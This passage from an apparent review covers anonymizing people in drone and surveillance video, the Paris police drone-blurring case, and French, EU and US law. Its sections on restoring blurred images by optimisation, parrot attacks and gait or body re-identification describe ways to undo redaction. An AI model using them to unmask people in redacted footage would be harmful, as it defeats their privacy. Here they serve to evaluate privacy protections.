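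A tool can also find a person without fully covering them. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested tools that blur faces in street footage from vehicles, and counted a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of it. On a public test set, a tool called UrbanAnonymizer found 99.1% of the faces but protected only 82.1%. Their own tool protected 97.8%, but it takes about three seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second would take 15 minutes.

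The tool missed 80 faces, 58 of them smaller than its 8-pixel size limit. Removing the limit would have protected 37 more faces but added 28,199 false blurs, about nine per frame. The wide drone camera in the earlier examples records a face three pixels wide from 120 metres, so a tool with this limit would not blur anyone filmed from that distance.

Buettner and colleagues also tested whether recognition software could identify faces that an older hiding method had missed. It matched 180 of 181 to the right person, but the database held the very same pictures, so a match was almost automatic. When the database held a picture taken five frames later, the software matched only 22 of 118 unaltered faces, most likely because they were small. Missing a face is still a privacy failure, but at long range it doesn't always reveal who the person is.

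### Covering the gaps between detections

When a detector loses a face for a frame, software can use neighbouring frames to keep the face blurred. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), which presents a collection of workplace video from wearable cameras, describes linking face detections into tracks, extending each track forwards and backwards, and enlarging the boxes before blurring.

Yang and Hostens (*OpenVeil*, 2026) measured how much such steps help on video from fixed cameras in Dutch calf barns. In their pilot footage, detections of one person were up to 3.4 seconds apart. Gaps that long would almost never occur if the misses were independent, so their software enlarges each box by 20% on every side and keeps it in place for two seconds before and after each detection. They tested this on 145 people in difficult frames, many of which they chose because another detector had failed on them.

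| Step | People covered, out of 145 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 120 |
| Larger boxes only | 137 |
| Longer-lasting boxes only | 136 |
| Both | 140 |

Five people were still not properly covered, and 28% of the frames with nobody in them were partly pixelated, though only over about 1% of their area. In a separate test, the software covered all 172 people the reviewer had marked. But the reviewer marked them while checking the software's own suggestions, so anyone both had overlooked would not have counted as a miss.

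Both measures are harder to use on a drone. Covering the two seconds before a detection means delaying the live picture by two seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres in those two seconds, so the software would have to shift each box to follow the ground. Human checking works only for recordings. One of the researchers reviewed 3,194 barn frames in about 2.4 hours, at a median of 0.6 seconds each. At that median speed, checking every frame of a ten-minute drone flight would take three hours.

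### Can somebody undo a blur?

Sarwar, Rinner and Cavallaro (2018), in *Concealing the identity of faces in oblique images*, distinguish three kinds of attack on hidden faces. In a naive attack, recognition software compares the blurred face with clear photographs. In a parrot attack, the attacker first blurs the photographs in the same way. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to restore the face before comparing it. Sarwar and colleagues considered the existing blur filters for drones vulnerable to parrot attacks.

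Their own filter uses the drone's height and camera angle to work out how many pixels cover a centimetre of the face. If there are too few for recognition, it leaves the picture alone. Otherwise it applies the weakest blur that should defeat a recogniser, and varies the blur from patch to patch using secret random numbers, which makes it hard to copy. They report that the filter resisted all these attacks, but they tested it on computer-generated faces, drawn as seen from a drone at different heights and angles.

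Early attacks on real pictures targeted text, and in 2016 two groups showed that software could read pixelated letters and digits. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) consider those results limited because they came from small datasets and fine-grained pixelation. Their experiments at Meta are a more serious test of the blurring that companies commonly use.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This spreads the detail out without discarding much of it, so in principle a calculation can gather it up again. In practice, blurring software rounds its results and takes shortcuts, which had made reversal difficult. Mahloujifar and colleagues got around this by searching for the original. Their program starts from random noise, blurs it exactly as the blurring software would, compares the result with the published picture and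 adjusts its guess. In mathematical terms, it looks for

*x*\* = argmin ‖*y* − *G*(*x*)‖

where *y* is the published picture, *G* the blur and *x*\* the guess whose blurred version comes closest to *y*. They gave each restored number plate to a standard plate reader.

| How they hid the plate | Characters read before the attack | Characters read after it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 35% | 88% |
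| Stronger blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| One block of average colour | 22% | 22% |

The plate reader scored 22% even when the plate was a single colour, so a score of 22% is no better than guessing. Pixelation withstood the search because many different pictures have the same block averages, and the program has no way to identify the original.

Pixelation did less well against a parrot attack, in which the attacker trains a network on images hidden in the same way. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained one on hidden house-number digits, and it recognised 84% of weakly blurred digits, 55% of those reduced to 4 × 4 blocks and 24% of those reduced to 2 × 2 blocks. Picking out one face among thousands is much harder than telling ten digits apart, but an officer who wants to know which of five suspects appears in a video has a task more like the digit test.

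These results are strong evidence about the methods but weaker evidence about people, because Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided real faces for ethical reasons and assumed an attacker who knows the exact blur. Buettner and colleagues found that software still matched about half of lightly blurred faces to the original picture, but only 3 to 4% after a blur roughly seven times as wide. They did not try to reverse the blur.

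Replacing a face with an artificial one leaves no blurred face to restore, though traces of the person may survive. *HYDRO* (2026) describes adding noise to the generated face and then cleaning up the result with a second network to destroy such traces. In *NullFace* (2025), an attempt to reverse the replacement raised the share of recognisable faces only from 0.08% to 0.31%. The attacker in this test did not have the settings used to create the new faces, so the test provides little evidence about an insider who does.

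### Recognising someone whose face is hidden

Re-identification software works largely from the body. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) reports that blurring every face made only a marginal difference to the software's performance. Newer experiments show how much of the body a privacy system has to change to prevent re-identification.

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, took 50 clips of people, most filmed from nearby, and hid the people in several ways. They gave recognition software a picture of a person from the first 40% of an original clip, and it had to find the same person in the last 40% of the redacted clips. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The table shows how often the first choice was correct for three kinds of software. The last column shows how many of the original people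 a detector could still find.

| What the software hid | Matched by body and clothing | Matched by gait | Matched by face | People still detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 83.0% | 98.4% | all |
| Face, with an artificial one | 97.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 96.2% |
| Whole body, with a blur | 78.7% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| Whole body, with grey | 6.1% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| Whole body, with a new person in each frame | 33.1% | 74.5% | 4.9% | 93.4% |
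| Whole body, with one new person per clip | 24.5% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 89.5% |

Replacing only the face did not protect people from software that looks at the body. The software's accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.5%, but that is a difference of about one clip, too small to be meaningful. Grey fill was the safest method, but it followed the outline of the body, which probably explains why gait recognition software still did ten times better than guessing. A plain rectangle would reveal less of the body's shape.

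The last row is the researchers' own system, which gives each person a different build, outfit and apparent age. Its remaining weakness is that copying people's actions also copies the way they walk. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which describes another system for replacing whole bodies, reports the same problem on MARS, a collection of pedestrian video. Software that identifies people by their walk was right on its first guess 24.7% of the time on the original video and 13.0% after replacement.

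The high scores in the table partly reflect an easy task. The software searched all the redacted clips, but the right answer always came from the same clip as the picture it started with. The person therefore usually wore the same clothes in the same light, often against the same background. In museum footage filmed with camera glasses, the software found only 29.4% of people even in unaltered video. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a larger search, through 5,332 redacted pictures, in which blurring cut correct first guesses to 9.4%, compared with 78.7% for blurred bodies in Chen and colleagues' test. With results this far apart, either number could mislead if quoted without its test set-up, including the strength of the blur.

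None of these experiments measured recognition in redacted drone video. *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025) provides the nearest aerial evidence, a dataset of 1,930 people filmed by 14 cameras on the ground and on drones. The faces are pixelated, yet the dataset was published for developing re-identification software, which suggests that people can be matched with their faces hidden. The drone systems tested in VReID-XFD, described earlier, probably relied little on faces too, but did much worse from high up, so height may protect people in a way that face blurring doesn't. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists a drone dataset, P-DESTRE, that covers several days, between which people may change clothes. Researchers could use it to test redaction under conditions closer to police work.

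The pixelation that Yan and colleagues proposed for drones might also leave people identifiable by their clothes. It divides the box around a large figure into blocks, about eight across and, for someone standing, sixteen down. The head is then about two blocks high, too coarse to show a face, but the other blocks still show the colours of the coat and trousers. Surroundings can also identify people. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is cut out but whose shirt number is still visible. On a farm, the work rota would also identify people.

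### What does a low score prove?

Researchers usually measure privacy by how badly a particular program performs on the redacted pictures, but a different program may do better. For example, *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports how often three recognisers still accepted the same artificial faces as the original people. Each recogniser's threshold was set to accept one stranger in 1,000, so a perfect method would score about 0.1%.

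| Method of replacing faces | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2Face | 0.105% | 0.628% | 1.082% |
| RiDDLE | 0.314% | 0.628% | 0.384% |
| iFADIT | 1.152% | 1.711% | 1.187% |

G2Face appears to hide identities perfectly when tested with FaceNet, the weakest recogniser on unaltered photographs. AdaFace, the strongest, accepted G2Face's faces as matches ten times as often. G2Face ranked ahead of RiDDLE in the FaceNet test but behind it in the AdaFace test. The acceptance rates are all small, but a city that had tested only with FaceNet would have chosen the wrong method.

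Whole-body tests have the same weakness. *ReGenHuman* (2026) criticises tools that change only the face, because they leave the body as it was. Its own system, like Chen and colleagues', replaces people with generated ones. When Chen and colleagues tried it on the museum video, ordinary body-matching software found 12.6% of people, down from 29.4%. Software trained to ignore clothing found 33.2%, the same share it had found in the unaltered video. ReGenHuman had changed the clothes convincingly but left enough of the build and hair for the second program to recognise people.

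Another common measure tests how well a network detects attributes such as a face, hair colour or formal clothing. The score is the mean average precision over all the attributes, and a lower score is supposed to mean more privacy. Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2025), in *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection*, applied it to 11 methods. Replacing everyone with a synthetic person came last, with a score close to that of the original pictures, because the network still detected faces and hair, even though they no longer belonged to the real people. Reducing the resolution of the whole picture scored well, although a human viewer could still make out clothes and skin colour. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend reading the score alongside a measure of how much each person's image has changed.

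These tests all used ready-made programs. Chen and colleagues say the next step is to study attackers who adapt to the redaction, and Buettner and colleagues did not test networks trained to remove blur. Someone who keeps a redacted video can also try again with newer software in five years, so a good result today shows at most that the redaction works against current recognisers.

### What does hiding people cost the drone?

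How much hiding people reduces accuracy depends on what the drone is looking for. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, hid the people in UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance video that includes robberies, assaults and vandalism, and tested whether software could still spot trouble. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software rates a random abnormal moment as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

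| Detection software | Unaltered | Blurred | Blacked out | Encrypted | Replaced by avatars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| UR-DMU | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| BN-WVAD | 83.6% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| PEL4VAD | 85.2% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

Blacking people out lowered the AUC least on average, by about 0.3 points, and encryption lowered it most, by about 2 points. These programs look for changes in short stretches of video and don't need to recognise individual bodies, so they don't need much of the detail. The differences are also smaller than the uncertainty in the results, since MGFN's developers had published 87.0% for unaltered video and Abdulaziz and Bondarev got 80.2% from the same software. The AUC also doesn't reflect a serious failure. BN-WVAD's false alarm rate rose from 48% on unaltered video to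 almost 100% when people were blacked out, which would make it useless to police. The videos came from fixed cameras, and a small figure seen from a drone gives the software less detail to work with even before it is hidden.

Hiding people does much more harm to software's ability to recognise what a particular person is doing. Chen and colleagues ran action-recognition software on the original and redacted clips and scored how similar its answers were, with 100 for identical. Replacing only the face scored 85.7, their own whole-body system 60.7, blurring 55.8 and grey fill 44.8. ReGenHuman kept more of the action, at 77.6, but body-matching software then found 63.8% of the people. Hiding who people are conflicts with keeping their actions recognisable because posture and movement are evidence of both.

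Generated people have an advantage over blurring when software needs to read posture. Buettner and colleagues compared body positions estimated from the redacted pictures with those from the originals, using a precision score out of 100. On their own recordings, pictures with blurred heads scored 54.1 and those with generated heads scored 79.6. However, recognition software matched 6.2% of the generated heads to the original person, compared with 4.0% of the blurred heads.

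Aslam and Nasrollahi (2025), in *Balancing Privacy and Action Performance*, build the compromise into training. One network alters the video, a second tries to recognise the action and a third stands in for an attacker looking for private details. The altering network learns to help the second and frustrate the third. Left to itself, it may destroy the movements along with the identity, so they add

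penalty = max(0, *D* − *B*)

where *D* is the average difference between the original and altered pictures and *B* a limit. The network can change the picture freely up to *B* and pays for anything beyond it. They report better action recognition with almost no extra leakage of private details. In principle a drone could run the finished network before it transmits anything, but the network has learned to defeat one particular opponent.

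Some systems work without a viewable picture. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes removing private information from the lists of numbers that a network extracts from a video. This does not help if the video has to leave the camera first, so a drone would need to extract the numbers on board. Nobody on the ground could then check an alert by looking at the video.

Wildlife surveys and crop maps can simply remove people from their images, because people are not their subject. In *Beyond Anonymization*, Ertan, Sahu and colleagues (2025) erased everyone from a large collection of photographs and used software to fill the gaps with a plausible background. Detectors trained on the edited photographs reached 87.5% of their normal precision, compared with 74.2% when the researchers discarded every picture that contained a person. The loss was greater for small objects, which are most of what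 aerial surveys have to find.

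## What happened when the Paris police deployed automatic blurring?

At the end of August 2020, the Paris police began automatically blurring people in live video from their drones. Within five months, France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority had both decided that the video was still personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The system's design and the legal reasoning are well documented, because the police's own note and both decisions are public. There is little evidence of how well the blurring worked, mainly one percentage in that note.

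### A court order with two ways out

During the spring 2020 lockdown, French police flew drones to check whether people were obeying the rules. Some of the drones played a message telling people to disperse. The Paris police also used drones to watch demonstrations, drug dealing and illegal motorbike stunts.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, took the Paris police to court. On 18 May 2020 an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ordered the state to stop using drones to enforce the lockdown in Paris. The flights could resume if the state either issued a regulation authorising them, after consulting the data protection authority, CNIL, or fitted the drones with devices that made it impossible to identify the people filmed, however the drones were used. The Conseil d'État (2020) restated these conditions in its December ruling.

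The interior ministry at first told CNIL that nobody in the pictures was identifiable. CNIL's inspectors had the police make a test flight on 9 July and found that people could be identified from the camera's pictures. According to CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021), the drones flew at 30 to 120 metres with 12-megapixel cameras that could enlarge the picture 6 to 20 times. If the camera was like the one in the earlier examples, a 20-fold optical zoom would have almost reached the surveillance standard's highest level from 30 metres.

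### What the police built

The police chose the technical option. *Traitement des flux vidéo provenant des drones* (2020), a Préfecture de police note dated 25 August, describes the resulting system. The police started from tutorials on a programming website and two free tools, OpenCV and YOLOv4. OpenCV processes video, and YOLOv4, an older YOLO detector, came already trained to recognise 80 kinds of object, including people. When a person was detected, the software blurred everything inside the box that YOLOv4 drew around them. The police could adjust the strength of the blur to meet legal requirements.

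The blurring ran on a computer on the ground with a powerful graphics card. A contractor supplied the computer and adapted the software to it for €24,000 in total. The computer itself cost less than €5,000 and could process video from all four portable units that relayed drone pictures to the command centre.

YOLOv4 still needed training to detect number plates and windows, which can also identify people. A second contractor supplied training pictures and retrained the detector for another €24,000. The version it delivered on 24 July was about 70% reliable, and the police expected a better one in early September. They did not explain what the percentage measured. If it was recall, the share of objects detected, about 30 of every 100 windows in view would have stayed unblurred in a typical frame. The police gave no separate figure for people. The detector had been trained to find people mainly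 on ordinary photographs, where they look much larger than in drone footage.

The police also planned to keep access to the clear video. On 30 July, the technicians and the public order directorate, which runs the policing of demonstrations, agreed to create a viewing profile that could open both the blurred and the clear video. Once the system was stable, they would replace that profile with two others, one limited to blurred video and one that could open the clear video on a dedicated machine in the command centre.

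The technicians added that they could extend the system to reversible blurring, counting people and reading number plates if the law later allowed it. Counting would take little change, because the software already detects people in order to blur them.

### The court looks at the whole chain

La Quadrature du Net went back to court, arguing that the police were still using drones at demonstrations. The Paris administrative court rejected its request on 4 November, reasoning that the police were not processing personal data because only blurred video reached the command room.

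The Conseil d'État overturned that decision on 22 December. The drone sent its video to a server, which split it into frames, blurred any personal data it found in each one and put the video back together. The judges reasoned that blurring was therefore one operation in a longer process that began with pictures from which people may be identifiable. Sending blurred video to the command room did not change the nature of the data the police had collected.

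The ruling would have been the same even if the detector had never missed anyone, because the unblurred pictures still went to the server.

The judges ordered the police to stop using drones to monitor gatherings on public roads until a legal text authorised it. They considered the matter urgent because the drones could film many people and might interfere with the freedom to demonstrate. They noted that the minister had offered no evidence that police needed drones to keep such gatherings safe.

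### The ministry's defence and CNIL's answer

Meanwhile, CNIL was pursuing its own case against the ministry over the flights in Paris and two other areas. The ministry argued that it had acted in good faith because the law had been unclear, and that blurring meant there was no personal data. It also told CNIL that technical constraints prevented it from blurring the video on the drone before transmission. The ministry considered a formal notice sufficient and called drones an undeniable operational necessity.

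CNIL rejected the argument about blurring in its decision of 12 January 2021. Many flights had taken place before the tool existed. Even with the tool running, the pilot saw the clear video. CNIL accepted that a pilot needs clear video to fly safely, but filming people and sending the video to the pilot still counted as processing personal data. The police had also recorded clear video during criminal investigations.

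Finally, CNIL found that police staff could gain access to the unblurred video, which the ministry had denied at the hearing. According to a police note of 23 November, the public order directorate could not open this video, but an engineer with rights over the whole system could reconfigure it to allow access. The police called this laborious and pointed out that these engineers answered to a different command. CNIL considered it enough that people working under the ministry's responsibility could do it.

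The ministry's claim about onboard blurring was plausible for the drones it had, but not for drones in general. A police force that buys finished drones may be unable to install its own software on them, and the Paris tool needed a desktop graphics card. But Lee and colleagues had already run face replacement on board a hovering drone in 2020. Small detectors now run easily on a police drone's computer, so the claim would be much weaker today.

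CNIL reprimanded the ministry for flying drones without legal authority, without assessing the risks beforehand and without properly informing the people it filmed. It also ordered the ministry to stop collecting personal data by drone until a legal framework allowed it, but could not add a daily penalty because French law exempts data processing by the state. Bloomberg's *France Bans Police Camera Drones Used to Enforce Lockdown* (2021) reports that the ministry could also resume flights if it prevented people from being identified, as the judge had allowed in May, but the order mentions only a legal framework.

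### Would blurring on the drone have passed?

Moving the blurring to the drone would have solved some of these problems but not all of them.

| Where someone could still be identified | Paris system | Same blurring, run on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| In the camera | Clear pictures | Clear pictures, at least briefly |
| On the pilot's screen | Clear video | Blurred, unless the drone also sends a clear feed |
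| In recordings | Clear recordings from criminal investigations | Blurred, unless the drone saves the original |
| Through an engineer | Could open the clear feed | Could switch off the blurring |
| When the detector misses someone | Visible | Visible |

Whether onboard blurring avoids data protection law depends on how strictly the decisions are read. CNIL counts capturing or modifying a picture of a recognisable person as processing personal data, and blurring modifies such a picture. Even a small onboard detector needs about 23 milliseconds per frame, so a clear picture would exist for at least that long. On a strict reading, this is enough for the law to apply, and only a camera that never forms a sharp image could fall outside it.

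A more lenient reading relies on the Conseil d'État's *Avis relatif à l'usage de dispositifs aéroportés de captation d'images* (2020), an opinion the government requested. It treats police drone images of people as personal data in principle, but allows an exception where technical devices prevent identification. Under EU law, the test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A clear frame that the drone overwrites at once, and that nobody can retrieve, might not count as personal data under that test. Neither the court nor CNIL had to decide this, because the Paris system let clear video leave the drone.

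Even on the lenient reading, a design would have to meet several conditions:

- The drone stores no clear frames and sends no clear feed, even to the pilot. The pilot would need a separate view for steering that is too coarse to identify anyone.
- Nobody can reverse the blur or turn it off, including the police's own engineers. The May order required protection whatever use the police made of the drones, so the reversible blurring they had in mind would fail.
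- The detector misses so few people, and the blur hides so much of each one, that nobody could reasonably work out who they are.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Tests show that detectors leave some people unblurred and that body shape and gait can remain visible after redaction, so onboard blurring alone would not satisfy that condition. Blurring could still be a useful safeguard because it would keep clear video off the police's servers, but the police would need legal authority to fly the drones.

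### What French law has allowed since 2023

The Conseil d'État had advised the government that a regulation would not be enough. Cameras that can fly close to homes and follow people affect basic liberties, and the French constitution reserves rules on those liberties for parliament.

Parliament's first attempt to authorise police drones failed in May 2021. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-834 DC du 20 janvier 2022* (2022), the constitutional court objected to the combination of weak limits. The law would have let police use drones for any offence, however minor, with no maximum area, generally no maximum duration and no cap on the number of drones. The court upheld most of a second law in January 2022, and a decree of 19 April 2023 put the new rules for police into effect.

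CNIL's 2025 summary of these rules, *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)*, lists six purposes for police flights: preventing crime in places especially exposed to it, securing gatherings that could cause serious disorder, preventing terrorism, managing traffic for public order, watching borders and rescuing people. Before flying, police need written permission from the prefect, the state's representative in each department. The permission must set the area and the maximum number of cameras. It lasts for the length of a gathering or, for other purposes, up to three months, and the prefect can renew it.

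Police can watch the video live or replay it during the operation. Afterwards they may keep it for at most seven days, during which nobody may open it except to report an offence to prosecutors. The Berkeley board proposed the same limit, compared with 39 months in New York. If the camera films the inside of a home, police must stop recording and must delete those images within 48 hours. Police must also inform the public about the flights, unless urgency or the purpose of the flight prevents it.

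The constitutional court added that a prefect may give permission only if less intrusive means are unavailable or would seriously endanger officers. The law bans face recognition on the drone, and the court extended the ban to software elsewhere that analyses the drone's pictures. New York's policy does not rule out face recognition by such software. The French rules described here cover preventive policing, while a separate part of the law governs drones in criminal investigations.

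The Paris police had built their blurring tool to cover the period until there was a law. The law that followed, as CNIL summarises it, does not require police to blur people in live video. Police have to anonymise only the recordings they keep for training.

### Automated analysis of drone pictures

French law also bars police drones from recording sound and from automatically linking their data with other personal data systems. Comparing number plates with a list of wanted cars during a flight would appear to break the rule on linking data. The drone rules do not mention object detection or tracking.

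The main obstacle to using analysis software on police drones is CNIL's general position on cameras with such software. CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) states that real-time analysis of people in public is forbidden in principle, unless it serves purely statistical purposes or falls under a temporary experiment. This would probably rule out a drone that flags suspicious behaviour in a square. It is less clear whether it covers software that only keeps the camera on someone the pilot has chosen.

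Parliament created the experiment in 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, to look for signs of terrorism or serious danger at large events. A decree that August applied it to images from drones as well as fixed cameras. The experiment was meant to end in March 2025. The constitutional court struck down one extension because it was unrelated to the bill that contained it (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Parliament later extended the experiment to 2027.

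A security law known as RIPOST, most of which the constitutional court upheld in summer 2026, extends the experiment to 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the software may also be used to monitor the surroundings of buildings and public places at particular risk, for up to three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. The association, which campaigns against the technology, expects this surveillance to become almost permanent and notes that the experiment's official evaluation committee had criticised the software's performance. While the bill was in parliament, the National Assembly adopted a government amendment, *Amendement n°907*, that expressly includes drone cameras.

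Police may also analyse recordings afterwards in a criminal investigation, under a magistrate's supervision. Their record with fixed cameras is a reason for caution. CNIL found no real-time analysis in the interior ministry services it inspected, but its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) describes other breaches. Investigators had used video analysis software since 2015 without first filing the required declarations. An update to one program, BriefCam, added face recognition that the ministry had not asked for, and investigators used it unlawfully in a 2023 case. Such features were still available in some of the ministry's software at the time of the decision.

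### Municipal police are still waiting

The January 2022 decision struck down a five-year trial of drones for municipal police, who answer to the mayor. The law would have let them film any sporting, recreational or cultural event, even one with no particular risk of disorder. It would not have given prefects the power to withdraw permission at any time, and in an emergency a force could have flown drones for four hours after only informing the prefect. The court struck down the same emergency rule for the national police.

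A new bill would allow municipal police to use drones in certain cases. The Senate passed it on 10 February 2026, and the National Assembly's law committee approved its own version on 29 April. The committee rejected *Amendement n° CL99* (Regol, Duplessy and colleagues, 2026), which proposed consulting CNIL on the drone training that municipal officers would receive. Such oversight may matter, because CNIL found in 2024 that six of the eight municipalities it inspected were breaking the rules on video analysis.

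The full Assembly was due to debate the bill in June, then in a special session in September, but the prime minister cancelled that session. Lemarc (2026), in *Le projet de loi sur les polices municipales va-t-il être enterré*, reported on 8 September that the debate still had no date and that many members of parliament believed the government had decided to abandon the bill. The parliamentary session ends on 28 February 2027. Even if the Assembly votes before then, the two chambers will probably have to reconcile their versions.

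## What does the law require of a drone that detects people?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, legal duties begin when the camera films somebody identifiable, before any software detects a person. In the United States, they depend mainly on who is flying the drone, what the camera can see and whether the state or city has its own rules. Detecting an unnamed person does not by itself trigger a legal duty in any of the three, and none has a general law that makes every operator blur people. How the statutes and rulings apply to software that follows unnamed people is much less certain than their wording, because courts have decided few such cases.

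### European data protection law

Companies, farmers, researchers and most public bodies in the EU have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers data about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly, and its preamble counts singling a person out as a way of identifying them. Video of a fruit picker therefore falls under the GDPR if the employer can look up who was in that row. A path on a map with no picture may also fall under it if somebody can link the path to a house.

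Hobby pilots can rely on an exemption for purely personal activities, but it is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Ryneš* case that a man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed a public path. A hobby drone that films a street would probably fall outside it too.

Private operators need a legal basis for filming. Few can get consent from the air, so most would rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that they need the footage for a real purpose and that the interests of the people filmed don't outweigh that purpose. They also have to tell people who is filming and why, record no more than necessary, and delete the footage once the purpose ends.

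The GDPR also requires "data protection by design", which means operators must take technical measures appropriate to the risk, the cost and the available technology. The regulation does not list blurring among its examples of such measures, so whether an operator needs it depends on the flight. An ecologist counting deer has no use for pictures of walkers and could remove them with free software, so keeping them would be hard to justify. A rescue team looking for a lost walker has a good reason to leave people visible.

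Anyone who systematically monitors a public area on a large scale must first write an impact assessment, which describes the filming, explains why it is necessary and sets out the risks and safeguards. Daily security patrols over a shopping district would probably need one, but a farmer's monthly crop flight probably would not. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the operator must consult the regulator before flying.

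Police follow a separate EU directive from 2016, which each member state has written into its own law. The directive contains similar duties on design and impact assessment, and police may process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. They also need a law that authorises the filming, which the Paris police lacked when they flew drones in 2020.

### Why following an unnamed person can escape the AI Act

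Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Biometric data come from measuring somebody's body or behaviour, such as their face or gait. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before searching. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current definitions of both terms.

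The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, which each member state can choose whether to allow. Police may search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes. They may also act on an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. The third exception covers suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya quotes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

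The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list three conditions in the definition of remote biometric identification. The software must be intended to establish who somebody is, work without their active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database.

The tracker that follows the woman at the junction, labelled track 17, links her boxes from frame to frame without looking her up in a database or trying to establish her name. It therefore fails two of the three conditions, even if the drone follows her for an hour. The draft guidelines give the example of software that follows somebody with a red scarf or a blue jacket without using biometric data. On its help page for the Act, the European Commission adds the example of police tracking a fleeing suspect across several cameras by clothing colour and body outline.

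Re-identification is harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, a combination of face, height, build and gait is biometric if it can uniquely identify someone, and a reference database may hold just one person's data. Re-identification software relies on build as well as clothing, and software trained to ignore clothing is even closer to biometrics. If police used a clip of an unknown suspect to search live drone video for the same body and gait, they could argue that they were only locating someone, not identifying them. A court might disagree, because the Act's exception for locating suspects suggests that the ban covers such searches.

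The draft guidelines interpret the Act's list of high-risk systems, but their reasoning should also apply to the ban, which uses the same definition. They are still weak authority, because the Commission published them as a draft in May 2026 and even its finished guidelines on the bans are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

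Software that the AI Act doesn't cover must still comply with data protection law. A police force that follows the person labeled track 17 home would still need a legal basis for the filming, but not the approval the Act requires for a live face search.

### Which AI Act duties apply now?

The Act's heaviest continuing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Makers must test the software's accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use it must assess its effect on people's rights. The classification depends on what the software is for, so two drones with the same detector can fall under different rules.

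| What the drone's software is for | Status under the AI Act | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people or finding a lost walker, without biometrics | Outside the biometric high-risk category | None |
| Following somebody by clothing and outline | Outside the biometric high-risk category, according to the draft guidelines and help page | None |
| Blurring people to protect their data | Outside the biometric high-risk category | None |
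| Measuring how fast each farm worker picks | High-risk, as software that evaluates workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring aggression from posture and movement at a public event | High-risk, as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring farm workers' emotions from their faces | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Live police matching of faces or gait against a database in public | Banned, with three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
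| The same matching on recorded video | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties in the table were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them by 16 months, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. One reason was that the technical standards that would tell manufacturers how to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

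The postponement matters most for recorded video, because the ban on live face recognition does not apply if police run the software on drone footage the next day. From December 2027, police searching for a particular suspect this way will generally need approval, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding. The Act makes an exception for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Until December 2027, the main limits are the 2016 directive and national law.

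### What American police may look at from the air

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant only if what they do counts as a search. Legal analysis of drones still starts from two Supreme Court rulings about crewed aircraft.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police had a tip that a man was growing cannabis in his garden, which was behind two high fences. Officers flew over it in a private plane at 1,000 feet (305 metres), recognised the plants by eye and used what they had seen to get a warrant. The US Supreme Court decided five to four that the flight was not a search, because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing.

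In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet (122 metres) looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The Court again found no search, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices reasoned mainly that a private helicopter could legally have flown there. They also noted that the flight had disturbed nobody and revealed no intimate details of the home. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, asked whether the public flew at that height often enough for Riley to expect to be seen.

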